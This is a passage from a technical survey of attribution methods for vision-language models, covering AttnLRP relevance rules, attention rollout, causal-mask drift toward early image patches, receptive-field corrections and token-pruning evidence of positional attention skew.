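The factor of 2 outside the brackets scales all scores equally. The factor of 1/2 inside them applies once for every attention step in a route, so longer routes lose more weight. Since the layer weights sum to one, all two-step routes together have at most a quarter of the weight of the one-step routes.

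Step 5 can give a lot of weight to words that carry little information about the image. Suppose "is" has a probability of 0.99, "red" has a probability of 0.6, and the prompt is equally relevant to both. The word "is" then supplies 62% of the combined map. Shen keeps such function words because they matter to how the model generates text, while Xing and colleagues keep only words that become less likely when the image is blurred.

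GLIMPSE uses only the decoder's attention matrices, so its map is token-level.

### The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats relevance as a quantity to be divided up. Suppose a linear layer computes *z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ, and output *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\epsilon}\,R_j$$

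The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the earlier example with *h* = 2*x* + 1, where the token's credit was 9 and the pixel's was 6, the rule assigns the missing 3 to the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) counts the bias as an extra input and so treats its relevance as preserved, but those 3 units won't appear on a map of the image.

The starting relevance is usually the logit of the chosen word. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a version that starts from the logarithm of the word's probability, which is negative unless the probability is one. LRP scores are proportional to the starting value, so evidence for the word would get negative scores. Researchers who use this version need to reverse the signs before ranking patches.

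### AttnLRP's rules for attention

A transformer also contains operations that the basic rule doesn't cover. AttnLRP adds rules for them.

An activation function such as GELU has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes to the input. The same applies to the division step in layer normalisation, where AttnLRP follows Ali and colleagues in treating the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derived this rule from a linear approximation around zero.

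Softmax turns attention scores *x* into weights *s*. If weight *i* has relevance *R*ᵢ, AttnLRP gives its score

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives a relevance of 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to a hidden constant. Achtibat and colleagues justify this constant by noting that softmax gives equal positive weights even when every score is zero.

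The split of relevance between the scores is partly arbitrary. Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same weights, but their relevance is 0.54 and −0.27.

When attention weights multiply value vectors, AttnLRP first divides an output's relevance among the products *A*ⱼᵢ*V*ᵢₚ that make it up. It then gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\epsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

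If the attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the values are 2 and 1, the output is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. If the output's relevance is also 1.6, the first weight and first value get 0.6 each, and the second weight and second value get 0.2 each. An attention sink with a tiny value vector therefore gets little relevance from this step, even if its weight is large.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that the rule for products violates implementation invariance, the principle that two ways of computing the same function should give the same attribution. For example, if a product of three numbers is computed as (*ab*)*c*, the rule assigns half the relevance to *c* and a quarter each to *a* and *b*. If the same product is computed as *a*(*bc*), *a* gets half instead.

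Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, which avoids splitting relevance between weights and values. However, their variant assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that determined those weights.

Some software described as LRP applies the rules to only part of the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks.

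### The handover at the visual tokens

LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, the page for AttnLRP's software library, shows a simple way to read relevance at any layer. The library changes the backward pass so that multiplying an activation by its modified gradient gives its relevance. For channel *c* of visual token *i*,

$$R_{ic} = h_{ic}\,\tilde g_{ic}$$

where *g̃* is the modified gradient. In LLaVA-1.5, this gives 576 × 4,096 relevance values, which become the starting relevance for the projector and then the encoder. The library's example code sums over the channels to get one score per token. A composed map has to keep the channels separate until it reaches the image, for the same reason that a gradient does.

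The boundary is also a good place to check the totals:

$$f = R_{\text{image}} + R_{\text{text}} + B_D, \qquad R_{\text{image}} = R_{\text{pixels}} + B_E$$

*B*<sub>*D*</sub> and *B*<sub>*E*</sub> are the amounts absorbed inside the decoder and the encoder, with the projector counted as part of the encoder. In a small example, let the patches be *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 2, and let one text token have the value *t* = 2:

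$$h_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.1 = 1.5, \qquad h_2 = 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2 + 0.2 = 2$$

$$f = 2h_1 + h_2 + 1.5t + 0.5 = 8.5$$

The basic rule gives:

| Where we read the relevance | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text | Biases so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's input | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Pixels | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

The visual tokens have a total relevance of 5. Propagating it back through the encoder assigns 4.6 to the patches and 0.4 to the encoder's biases. The relevance ranking also reverses between the tokens and the patches, because patch 2 supplied more than half of token 1.

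In LLaVA-1.5, the two stages absorb relevance in different places. Vicuna's linear layers have no biases, so nearly all of *B*<sub>*D*</sub> comes from the hidden constant in softmax. In CLIP, relevance is absorbed by biases in the attention, feed-forward and normalisation layers, and also by the learned position vectors and the starting vector of the class token, none of which belong to any pixel. The total at the pixels can therefore be low even when the code is correct, but the absorbed amounts should account for the shortfall.

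Comparing totals can reveal a missing rule or a broken connection between the stages, but it can't show whether the rules assign relevance to the right places. For example, giving all 5 units of image relevance to a random patch would preserve the total.

### How much relevance the text takes

Text can receive credit even when the evidence came from the image. Suppose a question token uses attention to take in evidence from a visual token. AttnLRP sends half the relevance to the value, which belongs to the visual token, and half to the attention weight. If softmax passed on the second half in full, the rule for products would split it equally between the query and the key. The question token would get a quarter for its query, and the visual token would get the other three quarters. Under Ali and colleagues' variant, the visual token would get all the relevance.

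This affects how to interpret the findings of Allouche and Keshet (2026) in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*. They ran AttnLRP through the language decoders of five vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and summed the relevance of image tokens and text tokens separately. Text received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be largest when the model answered incorrectly. The rule for products may inflate the text's share, but it applies to correct and incorrect answers alike, so it is less likely to explain the difference between them.

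Allouche and Keshet then adjusted the decoder's keys and values at each step to increase the image tokens' relevance. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on yes/no questions about objects rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The improvement supports a link between low image relevance and errors, though it doesn't confirm that the measured shares are accurate. Their maps are token-level because the propagation stops at the decoder's input.

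We can also measure the image's share by removing inputs. Yuan and colleagues found that several attribution methods ranked image tokens too low when text tokens were in the same ranking. In VTRACE, they therefore measure how far the log-probability of the response falls without the image (*D*<sub>*I*</sub>), without the user's text (*D*<sub>*T*</sub>) and without both (*D*<sub>*IT*</sub>). The image's contribution is

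$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

and swapping *I* and *T* gives the text's contribution. If the three falls are 4, 6 and 8, the image contributes 3 and the text contributes 5, so the image's share is 37.5%. VTRACE rescales the image scores to match this share, which leaves their order unchanged. The same correction could be applied to the image total from AttnLRP before it enters the encoder.

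The first token can also receive relevance. According to LXT's page, attribution for Qwen 3 is skewed toward it. When that token comes before the image, the relevance it receives lowers the image's total, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean the model used the image less.

### Continuing to the pixels

Little published work seems to run AttnLRP all the way to the pixels of a generative vision-language model. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on language models and vision transformers separately, and LXT lists them as separate model families. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* includes an example for OpenCLIP, which is close to the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. The main parts of a combined method are therefore available, but joining them requires further choices.

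One choice is how to control noise in the encoder. Achtibat and colleagues found that the basic rule worked well in language models but produced noisy maps in vision transformers. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by a small number and gives both sides large scores. For the linear layers of vision transformers, they use the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. For a positive output *z*ⱼ, with *z*ᵢⱼ as input *i*'s contribution, the rule is

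$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}+\gamma\max(0,z_{ij})}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k \max(0,z_{kj})}\,R_j$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to an output of 1, whose relevance is also 1. The basic rule gives the inputs relevances of 3 and −2. With γ = 1, they get 1.5 and −0.5, and with a very large γ, they get about 1 and 0. The total is 1 each time, so the check at the boundary cannot show which γ is best. A larger γ makes the map less noisy but also hides evidence against the answer.

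In a composed method, it would be natural to keep the basic rule in the decoder and switch to the γ-rule in the encoder, but it is less clear which rule suits the projector. Achtibat and colleagues say γ needs tuning for each model and dataset. A value that works for an image classifier may be wrong for LLaVA, because relevance enters the encoder spread over hundreds of visual tokens instead of starting from one class score.

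Other projectors and encoders need rules for their own operations. *HiLRP* (2026) sorts the operations in many kinds of attention into four classes, each with its own treatment. It covers cross-attention, which the Q-Former uses, and windowed attention, which Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses. Steps that only move values around, such as regrouping patches before a merge, need no special rule.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method that doesn't need separate code for each architecture. It follows the graph of operations that the software records when the model runs. Each operation passes relevance back once it has received all the relevance due from later operations. In principle, this could carry relevance through the decoder, projector and encoder in one pass, if the image preparation and both networks are in the same graph.

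## How the causal mask moves credit toward early patches

Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in a masked decoder. They advise normalising by the receptive field of attention first, but give no formula for doing so. A position's receptive field is the set of positions it can attend to, which under a causal mask grows by one with each step along the sequence. In a vision-language model, the visual tokens enter in raster order, so the bias toward early tokens moves credit toward the top of the image.

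### Four patches and one text token

Suppose four patches come before one text token, T, which produces the answer, and every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. T gives 1/5 of its attention to each of the five positions, patch 4 gives 1/4 to each patch, and patch 1 attends only to itself. Any difference between the patches' scores then comes from the mask.

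Rollout without the residual connection gives these shares:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Two layers | 0.457 | 0.257 | 0.157 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| Three layers | 0.668 | 0.211 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Routes over two layers | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A single layer has no drift. With two layers, credit can travel from T to a patch by way of any position in between, and patch 1 has the most positions in between. Its five routes pass through patch 1 itself, the other three patches and T, and their weights add up to

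$$\tfrac15\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15\right)=0.457$$

Patch 4 has only two routes, through itself and through T, with a total score of (1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 0.090. Patch 1 has 2.5 times as many routes as patch 4 but 5.1 times the score, because early positions divide their attention among fewer positions and so give each one more weight.

The number of routes grows quickly with depth. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, count them with a binomial coefficient. Between position *j* and the last position *n*, a decoder of *L* layers has

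$$\binom{n-j+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes, which for three layers gives 15, 10, 6 and 3 for the patches. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) reaches a similar result for the decoder's actual sensitivity to its inputs: it depends on a sum over weighted paths, and early tokens have more of them.

The route through T adds 1/25 to every patch's score. Credit moves toward early patches only because visual tokens attend to earlier visual tokens. Every patch would score 0.24 if each visual token attended only to itself, or if all the visual tokens could attend to one another, as Gemma 3's image tokens do.

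Adding the residual connection at its usual share of one half weakens the drift. T now keeps 0.36 of the credit, and the patches split the rest in the proportions (0.335, 0.257, 0.217, 0.191). Patch 1 scores 1.7 times as high as patch 4, down from 5.1 times. The residual connection lets credit stay where it is in one layer and move in the other, which creates routes with a single attention step that add the same 0.1 to every patch's score.

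### Text before the image

Placing one text token before the image gives that token the advantage that patch 1 had. In two layers without the residual connection, the token receives a 0.408 share of the credit, the largest of any position. The patches receive 0.242, 0.158, 0.103 and 0.061, so the ratio of the first patch to the last falls from 5.1 to 4.0.

The drift is steepest at the start of the sequence. In the five-token example, a token's two-layer share falls by 0.2 from position 1 to position 2, but by only 0.05 from position 4 to T. Text before the image occupies the steepest part of the curve, which leaves the patches on a flatter part. This text also draws some of the attention that visual tokens would otherwise give to earlier visual tokens.

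The same calculation for a prompt of realistic size uses 576 patches and 20 text tokens after the image:

| Text tokens before the image | First patch ÷ last patch, no residual | First patch ÷ last patch, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 132 | 3.3 |
| 35 | 85 | 2.4 |

Five tokens before the image roughly match Hugging Face's prompt format for LLaVA-1.5, and 35 match the original template. Rollouts of the same model on the same photograph can therefore show different amounts of drift if their system prompts differ. Text after the image also reduces the drift, because it adds routes that all patches share equally. With only one text token after the image and none before it, the ratio without the residual connection would be about 2,000.

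### What happens over 32 layers

These figures cover only two layers. For a deep decoder, the average position of the credit is easier to follow. Uniform attention from position *i* moves credit to position (*i* + 1)/2 on average, which halves its distance to the first position. Half-residual mixing leaves half of the credit in place, so each layer shortens the average distance by a quarter.

The prompt with 35 text tokens before the image and 20 after it has 631 positions. The credit starts 630 positions from the first token, and after 32 layers its average distance from that token is 630 × 0.75³², or about 0.06 positions. Any credit not on the first token is at least one position away, so the first token holds at least 93% of the credit. Every patch is at least 35 positions away, so the patches together hold less than 0.2%.

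Rescaling the visual tokens' shares to sum to one doesn't remove the drift toward early patches within the image. In this example, the first patch still scores more than 300,000 times as high as the last, and the map shows almost nothing but a bright top-left corner.

Wu and colleagues proved that such a collapse doesn't depend on uniform attention. In their theorem, *R* is the product of a causal decoder's attention matrices over *t* layers. As *t* grows, the share of the first token tends to one for every position *i*, and the share of any later token *j* shrinks at least as fast as

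$$R_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^{t}$$

Here *C* is a constant below one, and ε is a lower limit on every attention weight the mask permits. This limit exists if the queries and keys stay bounded, because softmax never gives a permitted position a weight of exactly zero. Some credit therefore reaches the first token in every layer and stays there, because the first token attends only to itself.

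The theorem also requires that the value matrices don't make the vectors grow without limit, and it leaves out the residual connection. Wu and colleagues extend it to other masks. If each position can attend only to a limited number of preceding positions, as in most of Gemma 3's layers, credit still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If the first *K* tokens can all attend to one another, credit converges on that group, and each member keeps a share. PaliGemma's image and prompt form such a group, so depth alone does not concentrate credit in one corner of the image. In Gemma 3, the causal mask still applies to text before the image, so credit can shift from the whole image to the first text token.

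Position encoding can work against the mask. Wu and colleagues analysed ALiBi, a scheme that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, with a slope *m*. After *t* + 1 layers, the credit at distance *x* from the answer is of the order of

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The binomial counts routes and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1). With a slope of *m* = 0.8, each added layer moves the peak about 0.8 positions further back. In the same analysis, RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect because the coordinates that matter most rotate slowly.

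They also trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a sequence in which the correct item was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks retrieved items near the start more accurately than later items, with every position encoding they tried. ALiBi's decay reduced this preference more than RoPE did. Because the drift affected the networks' answers, it can't be only a fault in how researchers draw maps.

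### A biased model or a biased map

If a decoder only averaged its inputs with the uniform weights above, patch 1's content would make up 46% of the final vector after two layers. Rollout's score would be correct, and the model would be biased. Rollout's map is wrong only if the trained network passes on less of patch 1 than the multiplied attention weights imply. Telling these cases apart requires measuring influence without rollout.

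Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, provide one for language models. They write each layer's matrix as (1 − λ)*I* + λ*A*, where λ is the share that comes from attention, and identify three forces:

- The causal mask moves credit toward early positions, and more so with every added layer.
- The residual connection keeps credit at late positions, and more so when λ is small.
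- A position encoding that favours nearby tokens also moves credit toward late positions.

The results for the mask and the residual connection assume that later positions attend, on average, to later parts of the sequence. Measured attention patterns very nearly satisfied this assumption. The result for position encodings applies directly to additive schemes such as ALiBi. RoPE rotates the queries and keys, so its effect can't be separated from their content in the same way.

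The theory also explains why rollout's usual residual share is a problem in deep models. With any fixed λ above zero, credit eventually collapses onto the first token, just as it does without a residual connection. Collapse is avoided only if λ shrinks fast enough with depth that its sum over infinitely many layers is finite. Real decoders have a finite number of layers, but the result shows that a residual connection alone is not enough to stop the drift.

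Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ in each layer from the lengths of three vectors: the incoming residual stream *X*, the attention output *a*, and their sum.

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X+a\rVert + \lVert a\rVert - \lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+a\rVert}$$

If *X* has length 10 and *a* has length 2 and is perpendicular to *X*, their sum has length 10.2 and λ is 0.11, whereas rollout would use 0.5.

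They tested ten language models on three text collections, giving 30 settings. Five of the models use ALiBi, and the other five, including three sizes of Qwen2.5, use RoPE. For each model, they measured how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to a small change at each of 256 positions, and averaged the results over many texts to get a profile. They compared this profile with three rollouts that differed only in λ. The distance between two profiles is the average distance credit would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the sequence length.

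| Share of each layer taken from attention | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| All of it (no residual) | 0.62 |
| One half | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

A distance of 0.60 corresponds to about 150 of the 256 positions, so the half-residual rule is barely better than ignoring the residual connection. The rollout with measured λ was closer in all 30 settings. Blanking out one token at a time instead of using gradients gave nearly the same distances on one of the text collections (0.64, 0.63 and 0.10).

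At 2,048 tokens, the half-residual rule did better on some ALiBi models. For the seven-billion-parameter BLOOM, the rule's distance was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for measured mixing. But for the RoPE models, the rule's distance stayed between 0.55 and 0.74, while measured mixing gave 0.04 to 0.12. A LLaVA-1.5 prompt falls between the two tested lengths, and the model's decoder uses RoPE.

In the profiles Herasimchyk and colleagues measured, both early and late tokens tended to have more influence than those in the middle. So these models do have a position bias, but standard rollout greatly exaggerates the part of it that favours the start.

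Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, looked for the origin of the bias in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. The final position was already most sensitive to the start of the sequence and to its own input. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction for the rotation to disturb. In the trained model, sensitivity had the same overall shape but with sharp local peaks. When the input consisted of 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks lined up with the boundaries between them.

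For uniform attention without a residual connection, Chowdhury gives the influence at a fraction *x* of the way through a long sequence as

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{L-1}$$

This equals 1 everywhere for one layer and grows without limit toward the start for two or more layers. The residual connection adds a spike at exactly the last position. In a vision-language model with the image before the question, that position holds text, so the spike doesn't raise any patch's credit. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that the spike differs from the broad rise toward the end that they measured in trained models. A broad rise could reach the last rows of an image if the question is short.

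*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) explains why a trained decoder can't simply eliminate the drift. The paper calls all the indirect routes between two tokens a "runway". The answer's position can attend less to patch 1 directly, but it can't remove patch 1's content from the later tokens that have already absorbed it. The paper's bound on how much one token can affect another is proportional to the product of the matrices *I* + *A*. Half-residual rollout computes the same product, apart from a factor of two per layer. Rollout's scores are therefore proportional to an upper bound on influence, and the actual influence can be far smaller.

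### How much carries over to image tokens

Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues, and Herasimchyk and colleagues all studied sequences without images. Their argument about routes also applies to image patches, because the mask depends on a token's position, not its content. *VidLaDA* (2026), a paper on video models, argues that the model learns to weight the first patch heavily because more positions can attend to it than to any other patch. That derivation assumes the first patch starts the sequence, but text usually comes before it.

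The effect sizes are less certain to carry over. The value of λ depends on vector lengths, which may differ between visual and text tokens. Visual tokens also repeat information across neighbouring positions, so removing one may change the answer little even if many routes lead from it. The measured profiles are also averages over many texts, while an attribution map explains one answer about one image.

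A more realistic λ would greatly reduce the early patches' advantage. If attention supplied 10% of each layer in the 631-token example instead of 50%, the first patch would score about 23 times as high as the last, instead of more than 300,000 times. This estimate assumes uniform attention, with no preference for nearby tokens, so it is not a prediction for LLaVA-1.5.

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) suggests that the mask affects the behaviour of vision-language models too. It attributes their uneven treatment of image regions mainly to causal attention over the image tokens in the decoder, but presents this as an assumption based on its observations.

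Replacing visual tokens can show whether a map's extra credit for early patches comes from the model or from the attribution method. Suppose the map gives the top row of patches twice the credit of the bottom row. If replacing the top row's tokens also lowers the answer's score twice as much as replacing the bottom row's, the model does rely more on the top row. If both replacements have the same effect, the difference in credit comes from the method and should be corrected.

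### Normalising by receptive field

The drift appeared clearly in a vision-language model when Lin, Wang and Tang (2024), in *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts*, used rollout to locate objects. They applied it to CogVLM, which divides an image into 35 by 35 patches, and the map collapsed into the top-left corner. They reduced the collapse by multiplying each column of the attention matrix by

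$$1-\frac{L_0-1}{L}$$

where *L*₀ is the number of positions that can attend to the token. If *L* is the length of the sequence, this factor equals *j*/*n* for the token at position *j*. It nearly erases the first token and leaves the last one unchanged.

Lin and colleagues passed points from each map to a segmentation model and measured how many objects it found in difficult driving scenes. The score was 0.1 with plain rollout, 8.5 with the correction, and 2.2 with attention from the last layer alone, so multiplying the layers without the correction was worse than using only the last one. The correction made the maps more useful for finding objects, but these scores don't measure whether it recovered the patches' actual influence on the answer.

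In the five-token example, a factor that depends only on position works for one residual share and fails for another. The table applies two such corrections once, to the two-layer scores, and gives the patches' shares among themselves:

| Correction | No residual | Half residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.476, 0.267, 0.163, 0.094 | 0.335, 0.257, 0.217, 0.191 |
| Multiply by *j*/*n* | 0.254, 0.285, 0.261, 0.200 | 0.148, 0.226, 0.288, 0.338 |
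| Divide by the number of positions that can attend to the token | 0.361, 0.254, 0.207, 0.178 | 0.224, 0.214, 0.242, 0.320 |

Lin and colleagues' factor divides a token's credit by the number of positions that can attend to it. Without the residual connection, this corrects too little, though the map comes close to flat. With half-residual mixing, it overcorrects and ranks the last patch first.

We can avoid this by running a second rollout as a baseline, with uniform attention and the same mask, depth and residual share, and dividing the real map by it. Uniform attention then gives a flat map. But if the baseline gives late patches almost no credit, the division magnifies tiny errors in their scores. With 32 layers and a residual share of one half, the baseline would vary by a factor of more than 300,000 across the image. It makes sense to estimate the residual share first and divide afterwards.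 The division also removes any real position bias in the model, so it suits a map meant to show what the answer drew on apart from position.

Abnar and Zuidema's warning also covers their other method, attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the most that could flow from each input to the output. In the five-token example, the flow scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, proportional to the number of two-layer routes. Dividing by the number of positions that can attend to each token would therefore make the flow scores equal, but it doesn't equalize the rollout scores.

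Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, adapted attention flow to decoders and sensibly required that every token get the same score if all attention weights are equal. Their printed formula divides the flow from token *m* to prediction *n* by 1 + (*O* − (*n* − *m*)) − *m*, where *O* is the number of tokens. The *m* terms cancel, leaving 1 + *O* − *n*, so the printed divisor is the same for every input token and can't change how the tokens rank.

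Another approach compares two maps of the same image. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (Han, Hyun and colleagues, 2025) uses half-residual rollout to find objects in videos and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to visual tokens. It subtracts a map for a question about the background from a map for a question about the object, mainly to suppress attention sinks. The subtraction also cancels any drift that adds the same amount to both maps, but not drift that multiplies the scores. If the object stands out equally at an early and a late patch before multiplicative drift, it will stand out more at the early patch afterwards.

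### The drift after the vision encoder

A composed map passes the decoder's drift on to the image. Take the four patches' half-residual shares from the decoder, and suppose each encoder output takes 60% of its content evenly from all four patches and keeps 40% of its own. Every patch then gets 0.4 times its decoder share plus 0.15:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
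| Read at the visual tokens | 0.335 | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.191 |
| Read at the image patches | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.227 |

The gap between the first and last patches shrinks from 0.143 to 0.057, but their order stays the same. A pixel-level map can therefore look much less skewed than a token-level map of the same answer even though nothing has corrected the decoder's error.

If the encoder mixes patches unevenly, the extra credit caused by the mask can end up at a late patch. Suppose visual token 1 took 60% of its content from patch 4 and the rest from patch 1, while every other token drew only on its own patch. The composed shares for patches 1 to 4 would be (0.134, 0.257, 0.217, 0.392). Most of the credit that visual token 1 gained from its early position would appear at patch 4, the last patch, where a correction based on position in the image would increase it further. Any correction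 for the causal mask should therefore be applied to the visual tokens, before the credit is traced back through the encoder.

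## Why measured attention often favours the bottom of the image

Rollout through a causal decoder moves credit toward the top of the image, but the last text token's direct attention to the visual tokens often favours the bottom. Most of the evidence comes from research on token pruning, which speeds up a model by discarding visual tokens partway through the decoder. FastV, a widely used pruning method, keeps the visual tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token. It ranks them by their attention in a single layer, so the surviving tokens reveal any positional skew, which is the part of a token's score that depends on its place in the sequence rather than on what it shows.

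### What survives early pruning

Endo and colleagues tested FastV on 12 benchmarks, using a model that joins SigLIP, an encoder trained, like CLIP, on captioned images, to the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 decoder. When they discarded 75% of the visual tokens after layer 3, the remaining tokens lay on average 80.7% of the way down the image. An even selection would average 50%, and keeping only the bottom quarter would average 87.5%. When they pruned after layer 8, 16 or 24 instead, the skew was smaller and the remaining tokens clustered more around the object in the question.

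The drop in scores depended on the task. It was 0.1% on questions about spatial relations, 3.7% on counting and 7.9% on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs. It was 42% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and 86 to 91% on four tests of locating a described object. Pruning after layer 16 had little effect on any of these scores. The answers therefore depended on tokens that ranked low at layer 3, so an early-layer attention map is a poor guide to what the whole decoder uses.

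Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the same skew in LLaVA-1.5 on 8,910 questions about whether an object is present. They also compared several ways of choosing which tokens to keep. The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks as a percentage of the unpruned model's:

| Tokens kept | 144 of 576 | 64 of 576 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
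| Highest attention within each local window | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| Highest attention overall | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| Lowest attention overall | 70.8 | 61.8 |

Spreading the selection over the image recovered much of the loss, which supports the view that the skew caused it. But even the spread-out selection did slightly worse than chance, so early attention seems to contain little useful information about which of several neighbouring tokens matters. The poor result for the lowest-attention tokens could mean either that attention identifies some necessary tokens or that selecting mostly from the top of the image is worse than selecting mostly from the bottom.

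### The explanation from position encoding

Endo and colleagues attribute the skew towards the bottom of the image to RoPE's long-term decay, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The bottom row of patches comes last in the image sequence, so it is nearest the question. They expect the effect to be strongest in shallow layers because earlier work on language models found more emphasis on short distances there.

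To test this, they left RoPE out of the attention scores used for ranking and kept it everywhere else. The average score on the four localization tests rose from 5.9 to 16.7 when they pruned after layer 3, and from 23.3 to 27.3 after layer 8. The unpruned model scored 53.2. These gains are good evidence that RoPE contributes to the skew in this model. The corrected ranking was still weak at layer 3, since keeping every second token in each direction scored 28.0 without using attention.

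They also shuffled the position encodings of the image tokens in the unpruned model. The localization score fell from 53.2 to 8.0, but the score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about scenes, only fell from 63.3 to 60.3. Localization therefore depends much more on patch positions than GQA does. The experiment measured accuracy, not how the attention changed, so it doesn't test the cause of the skew.

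Results from other models suggest that RoPE is an incomplete explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *D2Pruner*, averaged attention maps over 1,000 photographs and found that LLaVA favoured the bottom of the image, while InternVL and QwenVL favoured the edges. They suggest that LLaVA differs because it uses absolute positions, but only its encoder does. Its decoder uses RoPE, like the other two models' decoders. If RoPE's decay were the main influence in every model, InternVL should favour the bottom too.

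Prompts with several images can show the opposite skew. *Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) measured attention in InternVL3.5-8B over 2,600 samples and found that earlier images received more attention than later ones, whatever the task.

Accuracy doesn't follow distance from the question either. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* placed a picture at each position in turn in a three-by-three grid of pictures and asked whether any of them matched a caption. Averaged by row, LLaVA-1.6 was right 75.0% of the time when the picture was in the top row, 68.4% in the middle and 69.0% at the bottom. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better at the bottom (83.3%) than at the top (81.2%). Changing the resolution, which changes the distances, left the pattern much the same. The paper therefore rejects RoPE's decay as the cause of uneven accuracy. These results don't rule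 out the decay as a cause of uneven attention, but they show that a model can attend more to the bottom of an image without understanding it better.

### How direct attention and rollout can disagree

A preference for nearby tokens can produce a bottom-heavy attention map in one layer and a top-heavy rollout over many. Take the four patches and one text token from the previous section, but let each position's attention halve with every step back. The text token then gives patches 1 to 4 attention in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. If every layer has this pattern and we ignore the residual connection, rollout divides the patches' credit as follows:

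| Layers multiplied | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The attention weights are the same in every row, but each additional layer strengthens the causal mask's bias toward early patches. After three layers, this bias nearly cancels the opposing bias toward later patches, and after six the first patch receives more than half the credit. With residual connections, it would take more layers for the early patches to overtake the later ones.

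Two maps of the same answer can therefore favour opposite ends of the image even if both are calculated correctly. Averaging attention over layers should produce a skew closer to that of direct attention, because it doesn't trace credit from one visual token to another. A correction fitted to direct attention would make a rollout map worse by lowering the scores at the bottom, which are already too low.

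### Whether later tokens absorb the top rows

Early pruning might do so little harm on most benchmarks because later tokens have already absorbed information from the discarded ones. Endo and colleagues tested this by recording which tokens survived pruning, then rerunning the model with only those tokens entering the decoder, so the discarded tokens could not pass on any information. On every task, performance fell little or not at all compared with pruning inside the decoder.

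Their results for the ranking without RoPE allow a more exact comparison on localization, where losing visual detail matters most:

| Tokens chosen at | Others discarded after that layer | Others never enter the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Layer 8 | 27.3 | 28.3 |

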